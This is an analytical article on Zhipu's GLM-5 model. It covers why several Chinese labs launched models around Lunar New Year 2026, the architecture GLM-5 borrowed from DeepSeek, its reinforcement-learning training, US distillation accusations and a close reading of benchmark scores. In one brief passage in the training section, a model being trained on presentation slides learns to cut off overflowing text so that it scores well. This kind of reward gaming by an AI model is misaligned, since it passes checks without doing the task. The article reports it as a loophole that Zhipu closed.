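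ByteDance and Alibaba had the clearest interest in the holiday audience. In January The Information reported that both would release flagship models around Lunar New Year, and two people with direct knowledge said that ByteDance was preparing three: a language model, an image generator and a video generator. TrendForce's *ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek Reportedly Ready February Model Launches, Fueling China's AI Race* (2026) named the three models on 30 January. ByteDance released them between 12 and 14 February, the image generator in a "Lite" version. Both articles present the launches mainly as a contest between ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance's cloud business was challenging Alibaba's, and Alibaba planned a holiday campaign for its Qwen app to compete with ByteDance's Doubao. In that campaign, Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan on coupons for shopping through Qwen and counted more than 120 million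 orders in six days, according to Reuters.

The holiday audience is a weaker explanation for Zhipu's timing. People at home with their families are not an obvious audience for a model that writes software over many hours, and Chinese programmers were on holiday too. Zhipu also wanted customers abroad, most of whom were at work. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had told Reuters in September that overseas revenue was beginning to gain traction.

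The holiday could also have mattered to Zhipu because its staff were about to leave for it. A company that missed the second week of February would have had to launch with few staff or wait until the 24th. That would put pressure on any Chinese company with a nearly finished model, whoever its customers were.

### If each company followed its own schedule

Zhipu said in its prospectus that it had been completing a new version of its base model every three to six months, Zhitongcaijing's *Smart Spectrum Report* (2025) reported in December. A base model is trained largely from scratch and can then be improved in smaller updates. In its launch text for GLM-5 on Hugging Face, Zhipu compares the model with GLM-4.5, from July 2025. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, up from 355 billion, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion. If GLM-4.5 is counted as the previous base model,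 GLM-5 came a little over six months later, roughly on schedule or slightly late.

The timing of GLM-4.7 makes GLM-5 look early. Zhipu released GLM-4.7 on 22 December, almost three months after GLM-4.6, and GLM-5 only 51 days later. People who already believe Zhipu rushed can cite that gap, while others can cite the comparison with July, but I would not put much weight on either. GLM-4.7 was a minor update and GLM-5 a new base model, so two teams may simply have been working in parallel.

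GLM-5 came out only 33 days after The Information's article, and Zhipu almost certainly needed longer than that to train a model on 28.5 trillion tokens and then test it. Knowledge Atlas Technology says in its annual results that it moved to "Agentic Engineering", its slogan for GLM-5, in 2025. Zhipu could have shortened the final testing or changed the launch date because of news of V4, but that news cannot have been why it built the model.

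Zhipu and MiniMax also had new shareholders to please. According to Stock News' *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Shares Surge Over 10% Again Ahead of GLM-5 Launch*, Tang repeated in early February that GLM-5 was coming soon, and investors were buying shares in anticipation. A regulatory filing two days after the launch showed that Zhipu planned a second listing, in Shanghai. Moonshot and ByteDance had no listed shares, so none of this applies to them.

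Competition from other models also gave Zhipu good reason to launch early in the week, with or without DeepSeek. GLM-5 replaced the two-week-old Kimi K2.5 as the top open model on one testing firm's ranking, and Zhipu could expect Qwen 3.5 to challenge it within days. American companies were launching quickly too, although they had no Spring Festival to aim for. Recode China AI lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the same few weeks.

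Separate schedules can explain why so many companies had a model nearly ready, but they can't explain why six launches fell within six days. Suppose that each of the eight model lines released before the holiday gets a major update every two months, on dates unrelated to the others. The expected number of launches in a six-day stretch is then

$$8 \times \frac{6}{60} = 0.8.$$

Doubling the number of lines, to allow for companies that happened not to launch, raises the expected number of launches to 1.6. Six launches is high even for the busiest week of the year. Something caused them to cluster, and the holiday is the simplest explanation because it affected every company and they had all known its dates since November.

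### How far to trust the sources

The unnamed insiders were right about the plans for ByteDance's three models and Qwen 3.5, and about those of Zhipu and MiniMax. The Information's sources were wrong about when V4 would arrive, but they were describing a plan, and the article said the plan could change. In the published reports, none of these people explained why a company had chosen its date.

Zhipu didn't explain the timing in its statements either. Tang's letter to employees and the public, released on the day of the stock market debut, announced X-Lab, a new unit for unconventional research, and said GLM-5 was coming "soon", a word Tang chose partly for investors. The press release on 11 February covered coding scores and Chinese chips, and the launch text on Hugging Face covered the model's size and purpose. A company has little to gain from admitting that it hurried to get ahead of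 a competitor, so Zhipu's silence is only weak evidence that it didn't.

On this evidence, the holiday probably determined the week of the launches, and each company's progress determined whether it had something to release. Reuters' milder claim is plausible, but hard to separate from the effect of the holiday. Bloomberg reported that the big companies hoped to repeat DeepSeek's success of the previous Spring Festival, so DeepSeek may have influenced the 2026 dates mainly by showing in 2025 how much attention a holiday launch could bring. The stronger claim, that companies moved their launches to get ahead of V4, is unproven.

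Internal release calendars would settle whether the launches were timed against DeepSeek, if they showed a company's planned date before and after 9 January. So would a record of when the final version of GLM-5 was ready. If Zhipu had finished the model weeks before release, that would suggest it was waiting for the holiday. If it cut testing short in January, that would suggest it was worried about a competitor. The next Lunar New Year, on 6 February 2027, will be a rougher test. If launches cluster again with no DeepSeek release expected, the holiday is enough to explain the clustering.

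## How GLM-5 was built and what it took from DeepSeek

Zhipu used a great deal of DeepSeek's work in GLM-5, though the press described the company as racing DeepSeek. GLM-5 handles long texts with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method DeepSeek had put into an experimental model by September 2025. Zhipu credits the method by name in its launch text on Hugging Face. In the GLM-5 technical report, Zhipu and Tsinghua University describe the design more fully and also credit DeepSeek for several smaller parts.

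### Size and training data

Engineers call the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model "experts", and GLM-5 has 256 of them. Of its 744 billion parameters, 40 billion are active for any one token:

$$\frac{40}{744} \approx 5.4\%$$

The natural comparison is with GLM-4.5, Zhipu's previous base model.

| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 355 billion | 744 billion |
| Active per token | 32 billion (9.0%) | 40 billion (5.4%) |
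| Training tokens | 23 trillion | 28.5 trillion |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens | About 200,000 tokens |

Zhipu more than doubled the size of the model but raised the number of active parameters by only a quarter. A larger model can store more knowledge, and the extra size mainly requires more memory. Zhipu also cut the number of layers to 80. Chips that hold different experts exchange data at every layer, so fewer layers reduce the time spent on these exchanges.

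Zhipu first trained GLM-5 on 27 trillion tokens, with an early emphasis on code and reasoning. Another 1.55 trillion followed in three stages, with texts of up to 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The last stage used only 50 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the total. The programming material included about 10 million pairs of reported software problems and the code changes proposed in response, which is close to the work Zhipu wanted GLM-5 to do.

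Zhipu had already combined coding, reasoning and agent work in GLM-4.5, after years of selling separate models for each use. A person familiar with the matter told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that GLM-4.5 was due in April 2025 but was delayed until July by a late change of direction. The intervals between Zhipu's releases therefore don't reliably reflect its plans.

### How sparse attention works

To process a token, a language model has to work out which earlier tokens matter. If someone gives the model a long train timetable and asks about the 9.40 to Hangzhou, the answer depends on one row out of thousands.

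With ordinary attention, the model computes a "query" for the current token and compares it with a "key" for every earlier token. The results become weights, which the model uses to combine information from those tokens. Relevant tokens get large weights and most others get weights near zero, but the model has to compute all of them to determine which are large. Each token needs about as many comparisons as there are tokens before it, so a text of $L$ tokens needs about $L^2/2$. Doubling the length of the text therefore quadruples the work, which affects agents most because their contexts are long.

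DeepSeek added a cheap first pass, which its researchers call a "lightning indexer" and describe in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For the current token $t$, the indexer gives each earlier token $s$ a score:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H^I} w_{t,j} \cdot \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{q}_{t,j} \cdot \mathbf{k}_s\right)$$

The vectors $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{k}$ are small queries and keys that only the indexer uses. Their product is large when they match well, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The indexer makes $H^I$ of these comparisons, each with a different query, and the weights $w$ determine how much each one counts.

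The model then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary attention to those. It makes a new selection for every token in every layer, so if one layer leaves out a row of the timetable, another can still include it. Methods that use less compute often let each token draw only on a fixed window of recent text, which could leave out the 9.40 to Hangzhou if it were near the top of the timetable.

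For a text of 128,000 tokens, ordinary attention needs this many comparisons per layer:

$$\frac{128{,}000^2}{2} \approx 8.2 \text{ billion}$$

With sparse attention, nothing changes for the first 2,048 tokens, and each of the remaining 125,952 draws on 2,048 earlier ones:

$$\frac{2{,}048^2}{2} + 125{,}952 \times 2{,}048 \approx 0.26 \text{ billion}$$

That is about 31 times fewer over the whole text, and 62.5 times fewer for the last token alone.

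Zhipu reports a much smaller saving, a reduction in attention computation of 1.5 to 2 times for long texts. Much of the difference must come from the indexer, which still scores all 8.2 billion pairs. Each score takes little computation because the indexer uses few heads and low-precision arithmetic, but the total still grows with the square of the text's length. For long texts, the indexer accounts for a significant fraction of attention computation, according to *IndexCache* (2026), a paper on sharing the indexer's choices between layers.

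Even so, if scoring a pair took a tenth as much computation as attending to it, the reduction in this example would be more than sevenfold. Zhipu's figure may also cover other costs of running the model, since it appears in the same sentence of the technical report as the claim of 128,000-token contexts "at half the GPU cost" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models).

Researchers were still trying to make the indexer more efficient in November, when *ADIndex* (2026) came out. DeepSeek kept the indexer but reduced the number of entries it selects. The smaller version of V4 has an indexer in 21 of its layers and selects 512 entries at a time, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026).

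### Converting a finished model

Zhipu first trained GLM-5 with full attention, through all the stages described above, and only then converted it. It followed DeepSeek's recipe, which has two steps. In the first, engineers freeze the rest of the model and train the indexer to predict where full attention would put its weight:

$$\mathcal{L}^I = \sum_t D_{KL}\left(p_t \,\|\, \text{Softmax}(I_t)\right)$$

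Here $p_t$ is the share of attention that the full model gives each earlier token. Softmax turns the indexer's scores into shares, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two sets are. In the second step, the model uses only the selected tokens, and training adjusts all of its parameters to make up for the tokens left out.

DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens for the second step. Zhipu used 20 billion and found that this was enough. The reason for the gap is unclear, but DeepSeek may have been cautious because it was trying the method for the first time, whereas Zhipu already knew that it worked.

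Zhipu compared the full-attention and sparse-attention versions of its base model on four tests with texts of 128,000 tokens:

| Test | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Several questions about hidden facts (MQ-NIAH) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| One question with several hidden answers (MV-NIAH) | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Questions that combine facts from different passages (HotpotQA) | 66.3 | 63.0 |

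Leaving tokens out should not raise a score by six points, so differences of this size may be noise or a result of the extra training. The drop on HotpotQA could also be noise, although the test requires combining distant facts, where one would expect a sparse model to do worse. The two versions tied after Zhipu fine-tuned both on the same examples.

The selection loses information, although Zhipu also calls the method "lossless by construction". In Zhipu's own experiment on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, with a trained indexer but no second step, the score on RULER, a set of long-text tests, fell from 79.21 to 71.35 at 128,000 tokens. After joint training on 150 billion tokens, the score came within 0.35 points of the original.

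Zhipu tried several alternatives on another small model, GLM-9B, and they did worse. GLM-9B originally scored 75.28 on RULER at the same length. Giving every second layer a fixed window of recent text cut the score to 44.93, and choosing those layers more carefully raised it to 69.59. Layers that keep a running summary, the approach Alibaba took in Qwen 3.5, scored 64.00, or 67.03 in Zhipu's simplified version. This is only weak evidence against Alibaba's choice, because Zhipu was converting a model trained with full attention, and a model trained with such layers from the start may do better.

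### Smaller borrowings

Zhipu also adopted DeepSeek's method of compressing a model's cache of the text so far. The compressed cache stores 576 numbers, compared with 2,048 in the design Zhipu tested it against. At first, compression made the model worse: it scored 33.5 on the coding test HumanEval, compared with 38.5 with the larger cache. Zhipu then changed its training procedure so that each attention head could learn at its own scale, and the score rose to 36.7. Zhipu considers the two designs equal after this change, which is fair across the four tests it ran, although the compressed cache still scored lower on HumanEval.

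Another technique from DeepSeek's V3 speeds up text generation. A small extra module predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. DeepSeek trained a single layer for this, then used it to predict further ahead than it was trained to. Zhipu trained three layers with shared parameters, which take no more memory than one. On Zhipu's private set of prompts, GLM-5 generated an average of 2.76 tokens per pass, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

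Sparse attention went from DeepSeek's experimental model to a competitor's flagship in about five months. Zhipu published its modifications, so DeepSeek is free to use them in turn. This exchange limits how long any Chinese company that publishes its research can stay ahead on efficiency alone.

### Teaching the model to finish a job

To turn the base model into an assistant, Zhipu first trained it on examples of good conversations, reasoning and agent work. These taught GLM-5 to write out some reasoning before each tool call and to keep its earlier reasoning during long coding jobs. In footnotes, Zhipu credits Anthropic's Claude with introducing the first practice and notes that Claude has also used the second since Opus 4.5.

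Three rounds of reinforcement learning followed, starting with reasoning in mathematics, science, code and the use of tools. The method builds on GRPO, which also came from DeepSeek's researchers. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem, and a judge marks each attempt right or wrong. Each attempt then gets a value relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

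If 8 of the 32 attempts are right, each of those scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all 32 are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. Problems therefore have to be hard but solvable. Zhipu picked ones that GLM-4.7 rarely or never got right but that "stronger teacher models", such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

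Sparse attention caused trouble here because the software that generated the model's attempts and the software that trained the model on them sometimes selected different tokens for the same text. So the model learned from a slightly different computation than the one that had produced its attempts. With some fast selection routines, performance collapsed after a few training steps. Zhipu switched to a slower routine that always selects the same tokens for the same input, and froze the indexer.

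In the second round, Zhipu trained the model to work as an agent. It built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software problems in nine programming languages. In each one, a repair should make some of the project's failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed. Zhipu also added thousands of command-line tasks, and search questions that require facts from several web pages.

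These tasks vary enormously in length, so waiting for a whole batch to finish before training leaves chips idle. If 32 attempts run side by side, and 31 finish in five minutes while one takes an hour, the chips are busy for only 11% of that hour. Zhipu therefore put generation and training on separate chips. One group generates attempts continuously, and the other uses them to update the model whenever enough are ready. The first group periodically receives the updated parameters. Zhipu's system can run more than 1,000 attempts at once.

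The disadvantage is that a long attempt may begin with one version of the model and end with another, so training could reinforce steps that the current version would never take. Zhipu throws out attempts that began too many versions ago. For the rest, it compares how likely each token is under the current model and under the version that wrote it:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

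Training ignores any token for which this ratio is too far from 1. It also ignores attempts that failed because the practice environment crashed.

The third round covered general quality, including factual accuracy, tone and writing. Zhipu used human-written answers as examples of style, because a model that learns only from other models' answers tends to become wordy and formulaic.

Models can also learn to score well without doing the task properly. While training a specialist model for presentation slides, Zhipu found that the model had learned to cut off text that did not fit on the page. Zhipu closed the loophole by rewriting the program that displayed the slides.

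When a model is trained in successive rounds, each round can erode what it learned in the one before, which is a known problem. Zhipu addressed it by adding a final round of distillation, with earlier versions of GLM-5 as the teachers. DeepSeek had addressed it in V3.2 by combining training for reasoning, agent work and general quality into one round. Zhipu knew about that solution and did not adopt it, so GLM-5 is more than a larger copy of DeepSeek's model.

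### Running on Chinese chips

Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to chips from seven Chinese makers: Huawei, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. It gives details for Huawei's Ascend chips, where it aimed to fit the model into a single Atlas 800T A3 server.

Zhipu shrank the model's 1.51 terabytes of weights by storing the experts, which hold most of the parameters, at 4 bits per number and the rest at 8. This should reduce the total to roughly 0.4 terabytes. Rounding numbers this coarsely can damage a model, so Zhipu simulated 4-bit rounding during part of the training.

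The Ascend chips also needed new low-level programs for sparse attention. One scores the earlier tokens and picks the best in a single operation, so that the chip can calculate while it fetches data from memory. Another merges 13 small preparatory steps into one.

Zhipu reports that one Chinese server then performs about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves the cost of deployment for long texts. The comparison is unclear, because two of Nvidia's H200 chips have a total of 282 gigabytes of memory, too little even for the compressed weights. Zhipu may have meant two servers. In practice, Zhipu could serve customers on whatever chips it managed to get, which was useful because it ran short of capacity soon after the launch.

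All of this concerns inference. Training demands more of the hardware, because thousands of chips have to exchange results for weeks and a small numerical error can spoil the run. The technical report does not support the claim, made on some websites such as AI Productivity, that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips. Zhipu writes that GLM-5 was adapted to Chinese chips "from the first day", which readers could easily take to include training, but it describes only work on running the finished model.

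Zhipu does not name its training chips. The best clue is that some of the faulty selection routines were written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Zhipu saw them fail during reinforcement learning, which suggests that at least part of that stage ran on Nvidia hardware. However, some Chinese chips can run adapted CUDA code, and this evidence does not cover the first 27 trillion tokens of training.

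### The distillation accusations

DeepSeek published its sparse attention method and working code, so nobody disputes Zhipu's right to use it. American companies and officials have instead complained that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models without permission.

OpenAI sent a memo about this to a US House committee on 12 February, the day Zhipu announced GLM-5 in China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The passages that ChinaTalk reproduces name DeepSeek and otherwise refer to "Chinese actors" and "Chinese companies", without mentioning Zhipu.

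Anthropic made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on 23 February, counting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fortune (2026) reported. Those three include two of the companies that had released models before the holiday, but not Zhipu.

Zhipu appears, as Z.AI, in a US advisory on distillation by Chinese companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique in itself, but accuse six Chinese companies of using it maliciously since at least late 2024. They describe it as the core of the companies' development strategy.

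Zhipu is accused of having taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Zhipu released GLM-5 before either of those models was out. Anthropic's own figures for Zhipu also cover a period after GLM-5's release. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives them as more than 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days in June and July. If these accusations are correct, they concern Zhipu's later models.

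The advisory is careless in places. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. They also write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The article says the ministry had not answered the specific charges and, as far as anyone knew, neither had the companies. It adds that distillation is not obviously illegal and that American companies face lawsuits over their own training data.

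The commerce ministry had already responded in the summer to a similar accusation against Moonshot. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models. It also argues that distillation is common in both countries, which makes the denial harder to believe, though both claims could be true.

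The most relevant evidence about distillation in GLM-5 is Zhipu's remark that it used "teacher models", GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to check which practice problems were solvable. This falls short of distillation, because GLM-5 learned from its own attempts at those problems and not from the American models' answers. GLM-5 still depended on those models to some extent, since Zhipu used them to help choose its practice problems. Zhipu also says it filtered AI-generated text out of its mathematics and science data. Neither statement rules out distillation elsewhere, for instance in the example conversations used before reinforcement learning, but there is no public evidence of it.

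## What test scores show about GLM-5 and its rivals

Zhipu describes GLM-5 as comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It bases this on a long list of scores on public tests, or benchmarks, in the GLM-5 technical report. Here are some of them, with what the model has to do in each:

| Task (test) | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-4.7 |
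|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a real bug in a Python project (SWE-bench Verified) | 77.8% | 80.9% | 80.0% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 73.8% |
| Fix bugs in other programming languages (SWE-bench Multilingual) | 73.3% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 70.2% | 66.7% |
| Finish a job by typing commands (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 56.2% | 59.3% | 54.0% | 50.8% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Track down an obscure fact online (BrowseComp) | 75.9% | 57.8% | 65.8% | 74.9% | 67.6% | 67.5% |
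| Answer expert questions without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 30.5% | 28.4% | 35.4% | 31.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| Run a simulated vending machine business for a year (Vending-Bench 2) | $4,432 | $4,967 | $3,591 | $1,198 | $1,034 | $2,377 |
| Do office work, rated against other models (GDPval-AA) | 1,409 | 1,400 | 1,462 | 1,288 | 1,195 | 1,198 |

Zhipu itself ran most of these tests on GLM-5, but Andon Labs and Artificial Analysis ran the last two. In Vending-Bench 2, the model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

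GLM-5 beats the other three open-weight models on every test in this table except Humanity's Last Exam, where Kimi K2.5 is a point ahead. Its results against the two American models are mixed. Zhipu puts the average improvement over GLM-4.7 at about 20%, but the gains are uneven. GLM-5 earned 86% more than GLM-4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 but scored slightly lower on AIME 2026, a mathematics exam (92.7% against 92.9%). All six models with an AIME score got between 90.6% and 93.3%, so that exam is no longer useful for comparing them.

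Some of Zhipu's comparisons favor GLM-5. Zhipu reports that GLM-5 scored 60.7% on a version of Terminal-Bench in which the company had corrected ambiguous instructions. It says this beats Opus 4.5, but its figure for Opus 4.5 comes from the uncorrected version. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, GLM-5 scored 50.4% and Opus 4.5 scored 43.4%, but GLM-5 answered only the text questions, while the American models' scores cover the full exam.

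### The same test under the same conditions

Zhipu tailored its SWE-bench instructions to GLM-5. This is common, but it makes scores from different companies hard to compare. In February the team behind SWE-bench ran the current models itself, using the same simple agent program and instructions for all of them. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) gives the results. The first column below comes from Zhipu's table, except the M2.5 and Opus 4.6 figures, which come from AIgazine.

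| Model | Score at launch or in Zhipu's table | SWE-bench team's run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 75.6% |
| GLM-5 | 77.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.1% | 70.8% |

Every model scored lower, and GLM-5's drop of five points is typical, so Zhipu's instructions don't seem to have helped it unusually. (GPT-5.2 fell furthest, but it ran at a lower reasoning setting than in Zhipu's table.) M2.5, a much smaller and cheaper model, finished three points ahead of GLM-5. The test has 500 problems, and a score near 73% on that many has a standard error of about two points:

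$$\sqrt{\frac{0.728 \times 0.272}{500}} \approx 0.020$$

A three-point gap is therefore weak evidence that M2.5 is better than GLM-5, and no evidence that GLM-5 is better. The Hugging Face article gives another figure for GPT-5.2, 75.4%, which is below GLM-5's 77.8%, so whether GLM-5 beats GPT-5.2 depends on which figure is used.

### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines ten tests covering agent work, coding, science, long documents and factual knowledge. GLM-5 scored 50 on version 4.0, up from 42 for GLM-4.7, and was the first open-weight model to reach 50. It ranked above Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax's M2.1. M2.5 and Qwen 3.5 were too new to be in that comparison.

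This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Zhipu's claims, because an outside firm ran the tests and they cover more than programming. On GDPval-AA, one of the ten tests, only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did better than GLM-5.

Part of the eight-point rise came from GLM-5 declining to answer more often. AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know". GLM-5 scored −1, compared with −36 for GLM-4.7, and had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested. A score of −1 still means slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer makes the model more useful at work, even if it doesn't answer more questions correctly.

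In June, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) put Zhipu's later GLM-5.2 at 51 on version 4.1, 11 points above GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1's score of 40 is ten points below GLM-5's, but GLM-5 was scored on an earlier version, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

LMArena takes a different approach and has people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In its coding section, GLM-5 had a rating of 1449, first among open-weight models and sixth overall, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Kimi K2.5 had 1447 and Opus 4.6 had 1567. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a gap converts into an expected share of wins. For Opus 4.6 against GLM-5 it is

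$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1567-1449)/400}} \approx 0.66.$$

Voters would prefer Opus 4.6 to GLM-5 about two times in three, and would split almost evenly between GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. In the text section, GLM-5 was again first among open models but 11th overall.

### Zhipu's own coding tests

Zhipu also built a private set of tests, CC-Bench-V2, to measure whether a model can finish a whole piece of work. GLM-5 scores lower than Opus 4.5 on several parts of it. This makes the results more believable than most in-house scores, because a company has little reason to make up results in which its own model loses.

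One part has 220 tasks in building websites and apps, each with a checklist of about four requirements. Another AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, clicks through the finished product and marks whether it meets each requirement. The agent agreed with human experts on 94% of the 130 requirements Zhipu checked. A judge from the Claude family might favour Claude's work, but Zhipu does not say whether it tested for this.

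On the 49 tasks that used Vue, a popular toolkit for web pages, GLM-5 met 77.1% of the requirements and Opus 4.5 met 74.3%. Yet GLM-5 met *all* the requirements in only 32.7% of the projects, compared with 46.9% for Opus 4.5, or 16 projects against 23. GLM-5's mistakes were spread over more projects. If each of about 4.3 requirements had an independent 77.1% chance of being met, the share of flawless projects would be

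$$0.771^{4.3} \approx 0.33,$$

which is almost exactly what GLM-5 managed. Opus 4.5 tended either to get a project entirely right or to get several things wrong in it. A customer would usually prefer that, because an app with one broken button still needs someone to find and repair the button.

The gap was also wide on chained tasks, where GLM-5 scored 52.3%, Opus 4.5 61.6% and GLM-4.7 43.0%. Zhipu made these tasks from real changes to software projects that programmers had completed in 3 to 15 steps. The model works through the steps in order, building on its own code from the earlier ones. After each step, Zhipu's software reruns the tests for all the steps so far. In SWE-bench, by contrast, every problem starts from clean code that a human wrote.

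Errors build up along a chain because a bad edit in the first step can break the third, even if the model does the third step perfectly. Suppose that a model has a chance $p$ of making a sound edit at each step, and that a step passes only if its own edit and all earlier ones are sound. The first step then passes with probability $p$, the second with $p^2$ and so on. In a chain of four, the average share of steps passed is

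$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4}{4}.$$

GLM-5's 52.3% corresponds to $p \approx 0.76$ and Opus 4.5's 61.6% to $p \approx 0.82$, so a six-point difference in reliability at each step becomes a nine-point difference in the result. This is a simplification, since not every bad edit breaks something later and a good agent may fix an old mistake. Still, it explains why two models can perform similarly on single problems but very differently on long jobs, which is the work Zhipu was selling GLM-5 for. Zhipu calls the remaining gap significant and says closing it will take better consistency over long contexts and better self-correction.

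GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 scored about the same on the other parts of CC-Bench-V2. GLM-5 solved 25.8% of 85 server-side programming tasks, and Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%. GLM-5 was slightly better at finding the right file in a large unfamiliar project, scoring 65.6% to Opus 4.5's 64.5%.

### Fresh problems

A model can do well on an old public test because it has seen the answers. The SWE-rebench team tries to prevent this by collecting new problems every month from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It gives each model five attempts at every problem. Zhipu includes the January results in its technical report and writes that GLM-5 "can effectively generalize" to new problems.

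GLM-5 solved 42.1% of the January problems, with a standard error of 1.21 points, and GLM-4.7 solved 41.3%, with a standard error of 2.12. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.21^2 + 2.12^2} \approx 2.44.$$

The gain of 0.8 points is a third of that, so it could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from about 4 points worse to 5.6 points better. According to AI-Radar, there were 48 problems, so GLM-5 solved an average of 20.2 and GLM-4.7 an average of 19.8. But GLM-4.7 solved 27 problems at least once in its five attempts, while GLM-5 solved 24.

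On the older public tests, Zhipu had reported that GLM-5 beat the model it replaced by 4.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, 6.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 15.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zhipu is right that GLM-5 can handle new problems, since it was within two points of Opus 4.5's 43.8% in January. But the January results provide no evidence that GLM-5 handles them better than its predecessor. Zhipu also left out of its table Kimi K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model that SWE-rebench (2026) ranks first among open models in January, at 43.8%.

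The February problems make GLM-5 look better:

| Model | January, 48 problems | February, 57 problems | Cost per problem, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9% ± 1.06 | 65.3% ± 0.66 | $1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 51.0% | 64.4% ± 1.85 | $0.62 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% ± 1.21 | 62.8% ± 0.86 | $0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | 60.9% ± 1.45 | $0.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 | – | 59.9% ± 1.64 | $1.18 |
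| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% ± 2.12 | 58.7% ± 0.74 | $0.37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% ± 1.21 | 58.5% ± 0.66 | $0.21 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% ± 2.05 | $0.13 |

Here GLM-5 leads GLM-4.7 by 4.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.1, a gap too large to attribute to variation between attempts. Each model solved 40 of the 57 problems at least once, so GLM-5 leads because it solved problems more consistently. GLM-5 solved 30 problems in all five attempts, compared with 34 for Opus 4.6 and 24 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

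The two months are not directly comparable, because SWE-rebench also changed its method in February. It dropped a limit of 80 steps per problem and, for some tasks, began telling models the names of the functions that the tests would call. Either change could have helped GLM-5 more than GLM-4.7, or the January problems may have suited GLM-5 less. The standard errors are far too small to include the luck of which few dozen problems were used. That luck could shift a single model's score by as much as seven points, though it would affect the gap between two models less, because both face the same problems.

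M2.5's scores are the most suspicious, because it beat GLM-5 by three points on SWE-bench Verified but lost to it by eight on February's new problems. MiniMax may have tuned M2.5 closely to the kind of problem in the older test, or the model may have learned some of the answers.

### OpenAI gives up on SWE-bench Verified

Zhipu launched GLM-5 with a SWE-bench Verified score as its headline number. Less than two weeks later, on 23 February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that test, which it had helped create in 2024, and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

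The first is that many of the tests reject correct answers. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

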